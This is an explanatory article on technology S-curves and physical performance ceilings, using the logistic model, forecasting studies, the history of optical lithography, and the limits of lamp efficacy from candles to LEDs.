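# S-curves and slowing engineering progress as performance nears physical ceilings

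## What an S-curve is and what counts as a physical ceiling

In the study of technology, an S-curve shows technical performance rising slowly, then steeply, then flattening out as time passes or effort accumulates. Performance is something an engineer can measure, such as the light a lamp gives per watt or the share of a fuel's energy that an engine turns into work. Richard Foster, a consultant at McKinsey, made the curve a standard tool of business strategy with his 1986 book *Innovation: The Attacker's Advantage*. The flat upper end raises the practical questions of how much further a mature technology can go and whether a designer far more capable than any human engineer would get more out of it.

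Foster plotted performance against research effort, and Gans, Kearney and colleagues (2020) summarise his reasoning in *Choosing Technology*. Early work on a new technology yields little measurable improvement because researchers are still experimenting, failing and learning the basics. Later they apply what they have learned, and each unit of effort improves performance more. The gains taper off as the technology reaches physical or architectural limits.

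Murray (2008), in *Managing Innovation and Entrepreneurship*, teaches the S-curve using phthalic anhydride, an industrial chemical used in paints and soft plastics. Between 1940 and 1958, scientists at Allied Chemical, Monsanto, Chevron and other firms put about 100 person-years into making it more efficiently from naphthalene, and performance improved steadily. From 1958 to 1972 they put in another 70 person-years but made only limited progress, and eventually progress stopped altogether.

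The S-curve of performance is easily confused with the S-curve of adoption, partly because the same formula can describe both. The adoption curve comes from research on how innovations spread, and it shows the share of a population that has adopted a technology. A lamp can keep spreading into homes for decades after its efficiency has stopped rising, so adoption reveals little about performance. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (Tsai, Berleant and colleagues, 2023) excludes studies of adoption from its review of forecasting methods for this reason.

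### The logistic formula

That formula is the logistic curve, which forecasters also call the Pearl curve and which has its roots in the study of population growth:

P(t) = L / (1 + a·exp(−bt))

P(t) is performance at time t, and L is the ceiling. The term exp(−bt) equals 1 at t = 0 and shrinks towards zero, so P climbs towards L without reaching it. The constant a sets the starting performance, L / (1 + a), so a = 99 describes a technology that starts at one hundredth of its ceiling. The constant b sets how quickly P approaches L.

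Differentiating the formula gives the gain per unit of time, and dividing that by P gives the proportional growth rate:

dP/dt = b·P·(1 − P/L)

(dP/dt) / P = b·(1 − P/L)

The bracket is the fraction of the ceiling not yet reached. When P is small, the bracket is close to 1 and performance grows at nearly the full rate b, almost like compound interest. As P nears L, the bracket and the growth rate both approach zero. With L = 100, a = 99 and b = 0.2 per year, the values are as follows.

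| Year | Performance | Gain per year, in units | Proportional gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 19.8% |
| 12 | 10 | 1.8 | 18% |
| 23 | 50 | 5.0 | 10% |
| 34 | 90 | 1.8 | 2% |
| 46 | 99 | 0.2 | 0.2% |

An S-curve gets its shape because the yearly gain in absolute units peaks halfway up. The percentage gain falls from the first year onwards, so a technology that looks slow early on, on a chart with a linear scale, may be improving at its fastest percentage rate.

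The formula also makes it hard to estimate a ceiling from early data. At a performance of 1, a technology with a ceiling of 100 grows at 19.8% a year and one with a ceiling of 1,000 grows at 19.98%, a difference too small for any realistic measurement to detect. A forecaster who fits a logistic curve to a young technology will always get some value of L, but that value comes from the fitting procedure and can't be treated as a physical limit until someone derives it from physics. The curve's shape is also an assumption. The logistic curve is symmetric about its midpoint, while the Gompertz curve, another S-shaped curve in the review by Tsai and colleagues, is steepest at about 37% of its ceiling and then takes longer to cover the rest. Murray tells her students that the S-curve is "not a magic forecasting tool", and the record of real technologies often supports her.

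### Time and effort

The formula above has time on its horizontal axis, while Foster's curve has effort. The two are interchangeable only when effort per year stays constant, but many accounts treat them as interchangeable anyway. The Open University's *Innovation and the S-curve*, for instance, says "effort" can mean time, resource investment or something similar.

Suppose a technology gains 10 points of performance in each of four successive decades, while the industry puts in 100, 200, 400 and then 800 person-years of research per decade. Performance plotted against time is a straight line, but plotted against cumulative effort it flattens, because every 100 person-years yield 10 points in the first decade, 5 in the second, 2.5 in the third and 1.25 in the fourth. The first chart shows steady progress only because research effort doubles each decade. If effort stops doubling, the curve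 will flatten against time as well.

The opposite error is also possible. Murray reproduces data that Clayton Christensen, a scholar of innovation, collected on disk drives sold between 1970 and 1989. The amount of data per unit of disk area grew by an average of 34% a year, with no sign of an S-curve against time. When plotted against engineering effort, the seemingly constant rate of improvement became a rising one. A plateau against time can also mean simply that firms stopped paying for research. A cut in spending can explain little of the slowdown in the phthalic anhydride case, because effort fell only slightly, from about 5.6 person-years a year (100 over 18 years) to 5 (70 over the next 14).

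### Physical and practical ceilings

A physical ceiling is the best value that the laws of physics allow for a performance measure under stated conditions. A practical ceiling is lower, and applies once engineers have chosen a material, architecture and budget.

Home heating shows the difference between a practical ceiling and a physical one. A plain electric heater turns practically all of its electricity into heat, and because energy is conserved, it can never deliver more than one joule of heat per joule of electricity. A heat pump uses electricity to move heat indoors from the cold air outside, and commonly delivers about three joules of heat per joule of electricity. The physical ceiling for heating a home depends on the indoor and outdoor temperatures. With 0°C outside and 20°C inside, thermodynamics allows at most about 14.7 joules of heat per joule of electricity (the indoor temperature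 in kelvin, 293, divided by the difference of 20). The electric heater has reached its practical ceiling but is still nearly a factor of fifteen below the physical one.

Both limits in this example are physical, but they differ in what we hold fixed, so a claim that a technology is "at its limit" means little until we know which choices the speaker takes as given. Naphthalene is a similar case. Its molecule has ten carbon atoms and phthalic anhydride has eight, so even a perfect process wastes two carbon atoms per molecule. A pound of naphthalene yields at most about 1.2 pounds of phthalic anhydride, while a pound of orthoxylene, a raw material with eight carbon atoms, yields up to about 1.4. Switching to orthoxylene immediately raised a ceiling that no amount of research on naphthalene could have raised. Budget also mattered, because Murray notes that orthoxylene did not become competitive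 until the early 1960s, when advances in oil refining made more of it available.

Some plateaus occur because a technology depends on another that isn't yet good enough, rather than because of the physics of the task or the limits of the chosen design. Ayres (1987), in *The Industry-Technology Life Cycle*, gives the example of navigation at sea. Seventeenth-century scientists, including Newton, understood that sailors needed a clock that would keep time on a rolling ship. The eventual answer was a spring-driven chronometer, but good spring steel was hard to make before Benjamin Huntsman's crucible process of the 1740s. Such a barrier can look like a physical ceiling, and Henderson (1994), in *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary*, found that experts in chip-making equipment repeatedly mistook the performance of their day for an absolute limit.

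### Headroom and research productivity

Headroom is the gap between present performance and a named ceiling. One can state it as a ratio or as the remaining losses, and the two can give very different impressions of the same progress.

Raising a power converter's efficiency from 98% to 99% increases output per unit of input by about 1% but halves losses, from 2% to 1%. A customer paying for electricity will hardly notice, but an engineer who has to carry waste heat out of a sealed cabinet has half as much to remove. The loss figure matters even more when a process repeats. If chemists build a molecule in fifty successive steps, raising the success rate of each step from 98% to 99% increases the share of material that survives to the end from about 36% to about 61%, a gain of two thirds.

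The logistic curve itself looks different in these terms. Rearranging the formula gives

(L − P) / P = a·exp(−bt)

so the remaining gap, relative to present performance, shrinks by the same percentage every year from beginning to end (18% a year with the constants used above). An engineer who tracks losses near the ceiling sees steady progress in the very years when an engineer who tracks efficiency sees stagnation. Neither is wrong. The right choice depends on what the improvement is for.

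Equal gains in performance can differ greatly in value, even when the measure is well chosen. Ayres notes that a furnace at about 1,100°C can smelt iron ore into brittle pig iron, but converting pig iron into low-carbon steel in bulk takes more than 1,540°C. Raising furnace temperatures from 1,300°C to 1,350°C was therefore worth little, while raising them from 1,500°C to 1,550°C made large-scale steelmaking possible. Another 50 degrees would have been worth much less.

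To say whether progress is getting harder, one also needs a measure of what it costs. Research effort is the people, money or computation that goes into improving a technology. Research productivity is the proportional improvement divided by that effort:

research productivity = (ΔP / P) / research effort

where ΔP is the gain in performance. If performance follows a logistic curve with cumulative effort on the horizontal axis, research productivity is just the growth rate derived earlier, b·(1 − P/L), and it falls in a straight line to zero as P approaches L. Writers on the S-curve often use "R&D productivity" for the slope of the curve in absolute units, which rises before it falls. Under the proportional definition a logistic technology has falling research productivity throughout, so a decline by itself does not show that a ceiling is near.

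Figures on oil refining that Ayres took from a 1962 study by John Enos illustrate this measure. The first process for "cracking" heavy oil into gasoline, which William Burton developed in 1913, doubled the gasoline yield per barrel for a research cost of $92,000. Improved processes introduced in 1922, 1936 and 1942 cost $7 million, $11 million and $15 million to bring into use, and raised performance over their predecessors by 21.7%, 35.3% and 25.3%. Ayres reads this as a dramatic rise in the cost of each improvement, but research productivity did not fall evenly. The gain per million dollars dropped sharply after Burton's process to about 3.1% in 1922, held level at 3.2% in 1936 and then roughly halved to 1.7% in 1942. Burton's process is hard to compare with the later ones because it doubled yield, while they also greatly improved the octane rating. Ayres records no further improvement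 in performance after 1942.

### Where the flattening comes from

Foster himself attributes the slowdown to physics. A sailing ship can extract only so much motion from the wind, and refining its sails brings the ship closer to that limit without raising the limit. If physics is the only cause, a more capable designer would reach the ceiling sooner but stop at the same level as everyone else, unless they found a successor technology, one that does the same job by a different principle and so has a different practical ceiling.

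Ayres puts more weight on the search for designs. He compares a new technology to newly opened territory in which the first arrivals take the best sites, so later searchers find less for the same effort. Economists call this depletion fishing-out, and it can slow progress even where no physical ceiling is near. A better designer would search faster, but it is much less clear whether that designer would also find good designs that human engineers had missed.

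The remaining possibility is that the slowdown comes from how people search for improvements. Gans and colleagues argue that strategy, not physics, limits a start-up's long-run performance. In their account, a firm that rushes to exploit an early version of a technology ends up on a lower curve than one that explores for longer. Their main illustration compares Tesla with Better Place, an electric-car company that committed early to swappable batteries and went into liquidation in 2013. Both firms used lithium-ion cells. The comparison is weak evidence about ceilings, because the two companies differed in many ways besides their research and neither had come close to the limits of the chemistry.

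A laboratory experiment by Gustavo Manso and Florian Ederer, which Gans and colleagues also cite, better isolates the searcher's effect. Participants ran a simulated lemonade stand and could vary its location, recipe and price. Among those whose pay depended on profit throughout, 40% found the most profitable location, compared with 80% of those whose pay depended only on profit in the second half, which left them free to experiment at first. Both groups had the same set of possible stands, so the incentives alone changed how much of the available improvement people found.

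## How well real technologies fit the S-curve

Researchers have since compared the S-curve that Foster's account predicts with the measured histories of dozens of technologies. In 2005 Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis examined 14 technologies in four markets and found long plateaus broken by jumps, rather than single S-curves. This makes it hard to tell whether a technology has reached its ceiling, because a mid-life plateau looks the same as the final one until the next jump.

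### A forecasting contest

Sood, James and colleagues (2012), in *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*, tested S-curves against rival models on 25 technologies in six markets, from lighting and car batteries to computer memory. For each year they recorded the best performance of any product on sale, such as lumens per watt for a lamp or watt-hours per kilogram for a battery. They held back the last five years of each record, fitted the models to the rest and compared the predictions with what happened. One of the models was their own, Step And Wait, which treats progress as sudden improvements separated by waits of irregular length.

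| Model | Path it assumes | Median error (logarithmic scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Step And Wait | Irregular jumps | 0.20 |
| No change | Flat | 0.24 |
| Logistic | S-curve | 0.27 |
| Gompertz | S-curve | 0.31 |
| Exponential | Constant percentage growth | 0.45 |

The logistic curve did slightly worse than assuming no improvement for five years. Sood and colleagues then gave the models extra information, such as the year a technology was introduced and the number of its competitors. Step And Wait's error fell to 0.13, while the logistic model's rose to 0.31. In this round, Step And Wait gave the best forecast for ten of the 25 technologies and the logistic model for five.

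These results show that S-curves forecast poorly over short periods, but they are weaker evidence about the long-run shape of progress. Five years is a short time for some of these technologies. For incandescent lamps, the fitted model implies an improvement of about 12% every 20 years, so a forecast of no change over five years will usually be right. For magnetic storage, by contrast, it implies a gain of about 42% every 15 months. The researchers' measure of performance also exaggerates the jumps, because it changes only when a firm brings a better product to market, even though a laboratory may have improved the device gradually.

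Computer monitors are a good example of why a plateau in performance shouldn't be taken for a ceiling. Liquid-crystal displays first overtook cathode-ray tubes in screen resolution in 1996. Cathode-ray tubes had not reached their ceiling, however, and they regained the lead for a few years before losing it decisively in 2001.

### Steady growth over decades

Over longer periods, a different group of researchers finds neither S-curves nor plateaus. Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020), in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, review work going back to 1965 and conclude that performance grows exponentially:

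Q(t) = Q₀·exp(r·t)

Q₀ is performance at the start, and r is a growth rate that stays roughly constant for each technology but differs greatly between technologies. The evidence includes measurements of 30 technologies over decades by Christopher Magee and colleagues, and a 2016 study by Doyne Farmer and François Lafond, who found that performance follows a random walk around an exponential trend. Each year brings the usual percentage gain plus or minus a random shock, and the shocks accumulate. Singh and colleagues accept that short stretches of these records can look like S-curves, but say the resemblance disappears over longer periods.

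Singh and colleagues also estimated improvement rates for 1,757 technologies, which together cover about 97% of US patents. The slowest is mechanical hair and wrinkle removal, which improves by 1.9% a year and so takes about 37 years to double its performance. The fastest is software for managing client-server networks, which improves by 228.8% a year. Direct measurements exist for only about 30 technologies, which account for less than 15% of patents. For the others, the researchers inferred a rate from the position of a technology's patents in the citation network. Their method assigns each technology one constant rate, so it can't detect a slowdown.

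The exponential model came last in the table above, yet exponential growth describes decades of progress. This is partly because of the time span. Random shocks can easily outweigh five years of trend growth, especially in a slow technology, but over fifty years the trend dominates. The rates in the popular exponential "laws" also tend to be wrong. According to Kryder's law, the density of data on hard drives doubles every 13 months, but Sood and colleagues found that magnetic storage took 28 months to double.

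How well the S-curve fits also depends on whether a study covers one product generation or a whole technology. Singh and colleagues follow the record for a whole technology, whichever firm or product generation holds it, and a sequence of S-curves can add up to steady growth. Suppose a new generation arrives every 20 years, each with a practical ceiling ten times higher than the last. Engineers working on any one generation see diminishing returns as it nears its ceiling, but the record for the whole technology grows by about 12% a year on average.

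Exponential growth is also compatible with a physical ceiling, provided the ceiling is far away. When a technology on a logistic curve has reached a tenth of its ceiling, its percentage growth rate is still 90% of the initial rate. Decades of steady progress therefore show that a technology was far below its ceiling on the chosen measure, and that distance depends on the measure. The amount of data on a square centimetre of disk can double many times before reaching a physical limit, whereas an engine that turns 25% of its fuel's energy into work can double its efficiency at most twice.

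Singh and colleagues make the stronger claim that the trend doesn't depend on effort. They base this on earlier work by Magee's group, which found exponential improvement even in technologies whose patent counts did not grow exponentially. Patent counts are weak evidence for this claim because, although they correlate with research spending, the cost of each patented improvement can rise while the number of patents stays level.

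### Why a fitted curve rarely reveals the ceiling

Tsai and colleagues, who narrowed 5,498 search results to 25 relevant studies, report that growth curves remain a popular forecasting method. As the logistic formula showed, early growth rates give almost no information about the ceiling L, which remains uncertain well beyond the first few years.

The earlier pair of technologies both start at a performance of 1 and have ceilings of 100 and 1,000. After 12 years, the first has reached 10.0 and the second 10.9. If each measurement is accurate to within 10%, the forecaster can barely distinguish them, although one ceiling is ten times the other. A slightly different growth rate in the fitted formula would hide even that gap. By year 23, the values are 50 and 91 and the difference is obvious, but the first technology is then halfway to its ceiling.

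Debecker and Modis (1994), in *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, fitted about 35,000 S-curves to simulated data to measure how uncertain such fits are. Their rule of thumb is that if the data cover at least half of the curve and each point is accurate to better than 10%, the estimated ceiling will be within 20% of the true value with 90% confidence. Modis (2007), in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, gives the confidence as 95% for much the same conditions.

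The rule is hard to apply because a forecaster can't know that the data cover half the curve without already knowing where the ceiling is. The 20% error also accounts only for noise in the data. If the technology follows some other path, such as the jumps that Sood and colleagues describe, the real error can be much larger.

Fitted ceilings also tend to be too low. Modis, who by his own estimate had fitted between 15,000 and 20,000 logistic curves, warns that every fitting program flattens the curve as early and as low as the data allow. He compensates by making several fits with different weights on the data points and keeping the one with the highest ceiling. Even so, his forecast of the cumulative number of American Nobel laureates was 18% too low ten years later, though he points out that this was within the expected error. In technology forecasts, fitted curves are therefore more likely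 to level off too early than too late.

Modis argues that logistic forecasts hold under "natural circumstances", meaning the kinds of events that already occurred during the period covered by the data. If competitors launched strong new products throughout that period, the forecast already allows for more of them. This condition is reasonable, but it leaves out the case that matters most for a physical ceiling. A new material, a new architecture or a much better design method may have no counterpart in the historical data, and we can't tell from the fitted value of L how far any of them would move the ceiling.

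### Limits in the eyes of engineers

Engineers may misjudge where a limit lies, even though they know far more about their industry than a fitted curve can show. Clayton Christensen studied disk-drive components and found that different firms ran into apparent limits at different levels of performance. According to Singh and colleagues' summary of his 1992 work, the flattening was specific to individual firms. A physical limit should have stopped all of them at the same level.

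Christensen also saw that a mistaken belief in a limit can appear to confirm itself. According to Henderson, firms that expected a component to stop improving moved their money to competing technologies. Without that money, the component did stop improving, at least at those firms, and its performance record looked the same as that of a component at its physical ceiling.

### The long life of optical lithography

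Henderson's own study of photolithography, the process that prints circuit patterns on silicon, is the most detailed account of experts misjudging a limit. The manufacturer coats a wafer with a light-sensitive chemical called resist, projects the image of a patterned mask onto it, and strips away the resist that the light has reached. The remaining pattern guides the next step of manufacture, and a single chip may need twenty such rounds. The machine that projects the image is called an aligner, and its most important measure of performance is the smallest feature it can print. Aligners printed features of 10 to 15 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) in the late 1960s and well below one micrometre by the early 1990s.

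Henderson collected the cost of every product-development project in the industry from 1962 to 1986, and interviewed more than a hundred people who had worked on or around them. The machines' performance, plotted against cumulative research effort, looked much like Foster's curve, with fast early gains and slower, more expensive ones later. Industry experts had been predicting since 1977 that X-rays or electron beams would replace optical lithography, because both have much shorter wavelengths than light.

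The prediction rested on a standard formula in optics, the Rayleigh criterion:

resolution = k × wavelength / numerical aperture

Resolution here is the size of the smallest image the machine can focus, so smaller is better. The numerical aperture describes how wide a cone of light the lens focuses onto the wafer, and a larger lens has a higher value. The constant k accounts for many of the other factors, including resist quality and how tightly the manufacturer controls the process.

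In the late 1970s, aligners used light with a wavelength of 436 nanometres. Experts took k to be 1.0 and the largest practical numerical aperture to be about 0.167, which gives a resolution of 2.6 micrometres. They thought wavelengths shorter than about 240 nanometres would be difficult to use. (Henderson calls this the "i-line", which is actually 365 nanometres, but her calculation uses 240.) At 240 nanometres the formula gives 1.44 micrometres, which became the predicted limit of the technology.

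The figure of 0.167 for the lens came partly from the customers. A wafer is never perfectly flat or perfectly placed, so the image has to stay sharp over some distance above and below the intended plane. This distance, the depth of focus, is

depth of focus = 0.5 × wavelength / (numerical aperture)²

A larger lens reduces the depth of focus faster than it improves the resolution, because depth of focus falls with the square of the numerical aperture. Chipmakers of the time wanted a depth of focus three times the resolution. With k at 1.0, that requires 0.5 × wavelength / (numerical aperture)² to equal 3 × wavelength / numerical aperture. The wavelength cancels, which gives a numerical aperture of 0.5/3, or 0.167. Lenses with a larger aperture than this were no use to chipmakers as long as they insisted on the margin.

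As optical lithography machines approached their supposed limit, manufacturers put more work into controlling focus. By the early 1990s the leading ones managed with a depth of focus about equal to the resolution, instead of insisting on a larger one. By the same calculation, this allowed a numerical aperture of 0.5. At a wavelength of 240 nanometres, the change cut the depth of focus from 4.3 micrometres to about 0.5, so chipmakers had to position the wafer roughly nine times more accurately.

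Lenses also improved more than experts had thought possible. The standard aligners of the late 1970s formed their images with mirrors, which are hard to build with a numerical aperture above 0.167. Machines with glass lenses, which don't have this restriction, came onto the market in 1978, but their success wasn't clear until 1980. Experts also regarded lens-making as a mature science. Then Nikon and Canon, two Japanese companies with long experience in optics, entered the industry and made advances that their Western competitors took years to match.

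Meanwhile, better resists and tighter process control lowered k, the process constant in the Rayleigh formula, to about 0.8 in factories and below 0.5 in laboratories. Putting these changes into the formula one after another shows how much each contributed.

| Assumptions | Wavelength (nm) | k | Numerical aperture | Resolution (µm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted limit, late 1970s | 240 | 1.0 | 0.167 | 1.44 |
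| Larger lenses, smaller focus margin | 240 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Factory resists and control, early 1990s | 240 | 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Laboratory conditions, early 1990s | 240 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.24 |

With k a little below 0.5, the predicted limit is about 0.2 micrometres, which experts were quoting when Henderson wrote in 1994. The wavelength, which forecasters had treated as the barrier, is the same in every row. The sevenfold change in the predicted limit came entirely from quantities they had assumed to be fixed.

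Competing technologies had to catch up with optical lithography while it kept improving. Engineers designed the first X-ray aligners to print features of 1 to 1.5 micrometres, which would have been competitive if optical lithography had stopped improving when expected. By the early 1990s an X-ray machine needed to reach about 0.1 micrometres to be worth buying. This was especially difficult because an X-ray mask has to be the same size as the final pattern, whereas an optical aligner shrinks the image, so its mask can be about five times larger. IBM alone spent more than a billion dollars on X-ray lithography.

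Henderson observes that if X-ray lithography had replaced optical lithography in the 1980s, historians could have used the Rayleigh formula to explain the change by saying that the older technology had run out of shorter wavelengths. Nobody would have found out what larger lenses and better resists could do. Other technologies that appear to have been replaced because they reached a physical limit may also have had room to improve. Her study covers a single, striking case, so it can't show how often experts wrongly conclude that a technology has reached its limit.

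Chipmakers also passed the 0.2-micrometre limit, around the end of the 1990s. They later moved to laser light of 193 nanometres and put water between the lens and the wafer, which raised the numerical aperture to 1.35 and allowed features of about 0.04 micrometres in a single exposure. Around 2019 they began large-scale production with the much shorter wavelength of extreme ultraviolet light, 13.5 nanometres, about thirty years after the first forecasters expected light of ordinary wavelengths to be replaced. The most advanced machines now use this light with a numerical aperture of 0.55 and can print features of about 8 nanometres, though at a steeply rising cost.

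### Which ceilings to trust in advance

The Rayleigh formula held throughout this history. The forecasts failed because experts put in values that mostly described the lenses, resists and customers of their own time.

One can redo the 1977 forecast without those descriptions by keeping the wavelength at 240 nanometres and giving the other two quantities the best values that optics permits. In air, the numerical aperture can't exceed 1. For evenly spaced lines printed in a single exposure, k can't fall below 0.25. The formula gives 60 nanometres, 24 times finer than the limit experts announced. This ceiling also depends on conditions, and engineers eventually got around all of them by using water instead of air, several exposures instead of one, and shorter wavelengths. But the calculation's conditions are explicit, so an engineer in 1977 could have seen what would have to change to move the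 ceiling.

The limit on heat pumps is firmer still, because it depends only on the indoor and outdoor temperatures, not on the machine. A ceiling estimated from a fitted curve is the least reliable, because it comes with no physical conditions that anyone could check. Estimates based on the best current components fall in between. They can be useful for planning the next product, but they reflect what today's engineers know how to build, and a more capable designer might exceed them.

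The most trustworthy ceilings, those based on physics, are often too distant to help with near-term forecasts. Lithography took about three decades after the predictions of 1977 to reach features of 60 nanometres. A chipmaker deciding in 1980 whether to buy X-ray machines would have learned from the 60-nanometre figure that optics had room to improve, but not how quickly or cheaply engineers would make those improvements.

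## Lighting and gas turbines: gains that shrink as losses run out

Lamps and gas-fired power stations are now much closer to their physical ceilings than optical lithography was in 1980. Both convert one form of energy into another, so they can improve only by reducing the energy they still waste.

### How much light a watt can give

Engineers rate a lamp by its luminous efficacy, the number of lumens it gives for each watt of electricity. Lumens measure light weighted by how strongly the human eye responds to it. The response peaks at a green wavelength of 555 nanometres, where one watt of light amounts to 683 lumens. A watt of red light from a helium-neon laser, at 633 nanometres, amounts to only 160 lumens, and a watt of infrared or ultraviolet light to practically none.

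A lamp that turned all its electricity into light at 555 nanometres would therefore reach 683 lumens per watt, but everything it lit would appear in shades of green. White light has to include some red and blue, which the eye registers less strongly, so its ceiling is lower. Murphy (2013), in *Maximum Spectral Luminous Efficacy of White Light*, took a spectrum like the sun's and removed everything outside the visible range, which gives 251 lumens per watt. Trimming more of the red and blue raises the figure, but too much trimming makes the light stop looking white. Murphy puts the limit at 250 to 370 lumens per watt, depending on how faithfully the lamp has to show colours and how warm the light looks.

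*2022 Solid-State Lighting R&D Opportunities* (Pattison, Hansen and colleagues, 2022), a report for the US Department of Energy, uses a higher limit of about 414 lumens per watt. The difference comes mainly from the shape of the spectrum. Murphy's limit assumes a continuous band of colours, but a lamp can exceed it with a few narrow bands at well-chosen wavelengths. Murphy cites a calculation of 408 lumens per watt for a mixture of four such bands, but points out that errors of around 10% in their relative strengths would spoil the colours.

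Murphy also splits efficacy into two factors:

luminous efficacy = (lumens per watt of light emitted) × (watts of light per watt of electricity)

One compact fluorescent lamp was measured at 349 lumens per watt of radiation, but it turned only about 16% of its electricity into radiation, so it produced 56 lumens per watt of electricity. A filament bulb turns nearly all its electricity into radiation, but at a filament temperature of 2,800 kelvin only about 6% of that radiation is visible, so it produces about 15 lumens per watt of electricity.

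### From candles to fluorescent tubes

The figures for flames in the table below are the economist William Nordhaus's 1996 estimates, as given in HumanProgress' *Lighting costs near nothing now*. The figures for electric lamps before the LED (light-emitting diode) come from *The electric lamp*, a history that the General Electric scientists Anderson and Saby wrote for the light bulb's centenary in 1979. The LED figures are from Pattison and colleagues.

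| Light source | Date | Lumens per watt |
|---|---|---|
| Open fire | Prehistoric | 0.002 |
| Candle of sperm-whale wax | Before electric light | 0.10 |
| Early town-gas lamp | Before electric light | 0.25 |
| Edison's carbon filament | 1879 | 1.4 |
| Early tungsten filament | About 1904 | 7.8 |
| 100-watt tungsten bulb | 1979 | 17.5 |
| Fluorescent tube | 1979 | 80 |
| White LED | Mid-2000s | 35 |
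| White LED, best on sale | 2020 | 210 |

A hotter filament emits a larger share of its radiation as visible light, so improving the filament lamp was largely a search for materials that could withstand heat. Carbon filaments ran at about 1,700°C and lasted around 300 hours before they evaporated. By 1900 Edison believed the carbon lamp could improve no further, and it improved only once more. Tungsten, which melts at 3,380°C, then displaced every other filament within about ten years.

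Irving Langmuir of General Electric improved the tungsten lamp by filling the bulb with an inert gas, which slowed evaporation and allowed a hotter filament. Anderson and Saby call this perhaps the last major gain in efficacy for the common bulb. In 1958 two engineers added a halogen such as iodine, which carries evaporated tungsten from the glass back towards the filament. Halogen lamps can run above 3,000 kelvin instead of the usual 2,800, and exceed 20 lumens per watt.

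Murphy's method gives about 43 lumens per watt for an ideal radiator at tungsten's melting point. The ordinary bulb levelled off at about 40% of that, because a filament close to melting would evaporate almost at once. Engineers also knew they could improve efficacy without a hotter filament by using a coating that reflected infrared light back onto the filament, keeping it hot with less electricity. Anderson and Saby thought this could double efficacy. Inventors had obtained about 50 US patents on the idea since 1912, but it required a nearly perfect reflector with the filament placed precisely inside it. The cheap household bulb levelled off because of its price and the lifetime customers expected, while this improvement was still unused.

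The next large gain came from the fluorescent tube, which doesn't need to glow with heat. An electric current passes through mercury vapour and produces ultraviolet light, which a phosphor coating turns into visible light. A typical tube in 1979 turned 23% of its electricity into visible light and lost 32% in the phosphor, 20% at the ends of the tube and 17% as conducted heat.

The phosphor loss is largely due to physics. The energy of a photon, or packet of light, is inversely proportional to its wavelength. When a phosphor absorbs an ultraviolet photon at 254 nanometres and emits a green one at 555, the green photon carries only 254/555, or 46%, of the energy. Anderson and Saby discuss two ways to reduce this loss. Cadmium vapour emits ultraviolet light of a longer wavelength and might have raised efficacy by up to 28%, but cadmium is toxic and the tube would have had to run very hot. A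 phosphor that emitted two visible photons for each ultraviolet one would have helped more, but the known ones were very inefficient. The best fluorescent tubes eventually levelled off at around 100 lumens per watt.

Some lamps produced more light per watt by giving up colour quality. The low-pressure sodium lamp, once common along roads, reached 183 lumens per watt in 1979 because it emits almost all of its visible light at a yellow wavelength to which the eye is very sensitive. Attempts to improve its colour shifted energy away from that wavelength and lowered its efficacy.

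Anderson and Saby looked back over the century and concluded that most of the very large gains came from new combinations of phenomena or technologies. They described LEDs as suitable for watches and calculators but too expensive and inefficient for general lighting.

### LEDs and their remaining losses

Most white LEDs combine a chip that emits blue light with a phosphor that turns part of it into yellow, green and red. Because the light starts out blue, at about 450 nanometres, a green photon keeps about 81% of the original energy, compared with 46% in a fluorescent tube. The LED therefore has a much higher practical ceiling, though both use phosphors.

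Under a standard test, the efficacy of these white LEDs rose from about 85 to 185 lumens per watt in the decade to 2020. Pattison and colleagues put the practical ceiling of the design at about 250, or 60% of the 414 that a lossless lamp could reach. Part of the gap comes from turning blue photons into red ones, which loses more energy than turning them into green ones. Red phosphors also emit some of their light in the deep red, where the eye barely responds.

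Manufacturers can reduce other losses by spending more. A blue LED becomes less efficient as more current passes through each square centimetre of the chip, an effect called droop. Spreading the same current over more chips avoids much of it, but the lamp then costs more. The best LEDs on sale in 2020 reached 210 lumens per watt partly because they ran at a low current. The rest of the lamp causes further losses. In a good office ceiling light, heating of the LEDs leaves 93% of the rated output, the power supply passes on 88% and the optics 92%. Together these leave about 75%, which reduces the LED's 210 lumens per watt to 158 for the whole light.

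A lamp that mixes light from red, green, blue and amber LEDs needs no phosphor. Pattison and colleagues estimate that such a lamp could reach about 330 lumens per watt, but in 2020 the design reached only 138 because green and amber LEDs were inefficient. Efficient green and amber LEDs would raise the practical ceiling of LED lighting by about a third, a gain that better phosphors could not provide.

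Estimates of the maximum efficacy of LEDs have risen repeatedly, as estimates of the limits of lithography did. In 2010, 200 lumens per watt was considered the theoretical maximum, according to LEDinside's *Cree Broke LED Efficacy Records with 231 Lumen Per Watt*, but the American manufacturer Cree later reported 231 in its laboratory. The US Department of Energy's earlier practical limits, quoted in DigiKey's *Manufacturers Make Steady Progress Towards DOE LED Efficacy Target*, were 199 for LEDs with a phosphor and 266 for colour mixing, compared with 250 and 330 in 2022. But the department overestimated how quickly LEDs would improve. In 2017 it forecast that typical cool-white LEDs would reach 218 lumens per watt in 2020, according to LEDs Magazine's *US DOE publishes 2017 SSL R&D plan for LED and OLED technology*. Pattison and colleagues give 185 for that year, although the test conditions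 may differ.

Kim's *Samsung Electronics Launches LED Package for Indoor Lighting* reported Samsung's claim of 235 lumens per watt for an LED launched in 2021, which is still one of the highest figures among products on sale. LightNOW (2025) covered a Chinese manufacturer's claim of 250 lumens per watt for a complete streetlight, but noted that nobody had verified it independently. The claim is doubtful because the best outdoor lights in 2020 kept only about 72% of the output of their LEDs. At that rate, the streetlight would need LEDs of nearly 350 lumens per watt, far above the estimated ceiling for the phosphor design. Recolight's *Chinese street light 'breaks 250 lm/W barrier'* adds that the manufacturer's previous best in the same series was 175 lumens per watt, and that efficacy tends to drop significantly as the LEDs warm up inside a light.

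Starting from 235 lumens per watt, efficacy can rise by a factor of about 1.06 to reach the practical ceiling with a phosphor, 1.4 to reach the ceiling for colour mixing, and 1.8 to match a lossless white lamp. The diminishing gains are easier to see in the electricity needed to produce 860 lumens, the light of a traditional 60-watt bulb.

| Light source | Lumens per watt | Watts for 860 lumens | Watts saved over the row above |
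|---|---|---|---|
| 60-watt bulb | 14.3 | 60 | |
| Fluorescent tube | 80 | 10.8 | 49.2 |
| Good LED ceiling light, 2020 | 158 | 5.4 | 5.3 |
| Lossless white lamp | 414 | 2.1 | 3.4 |

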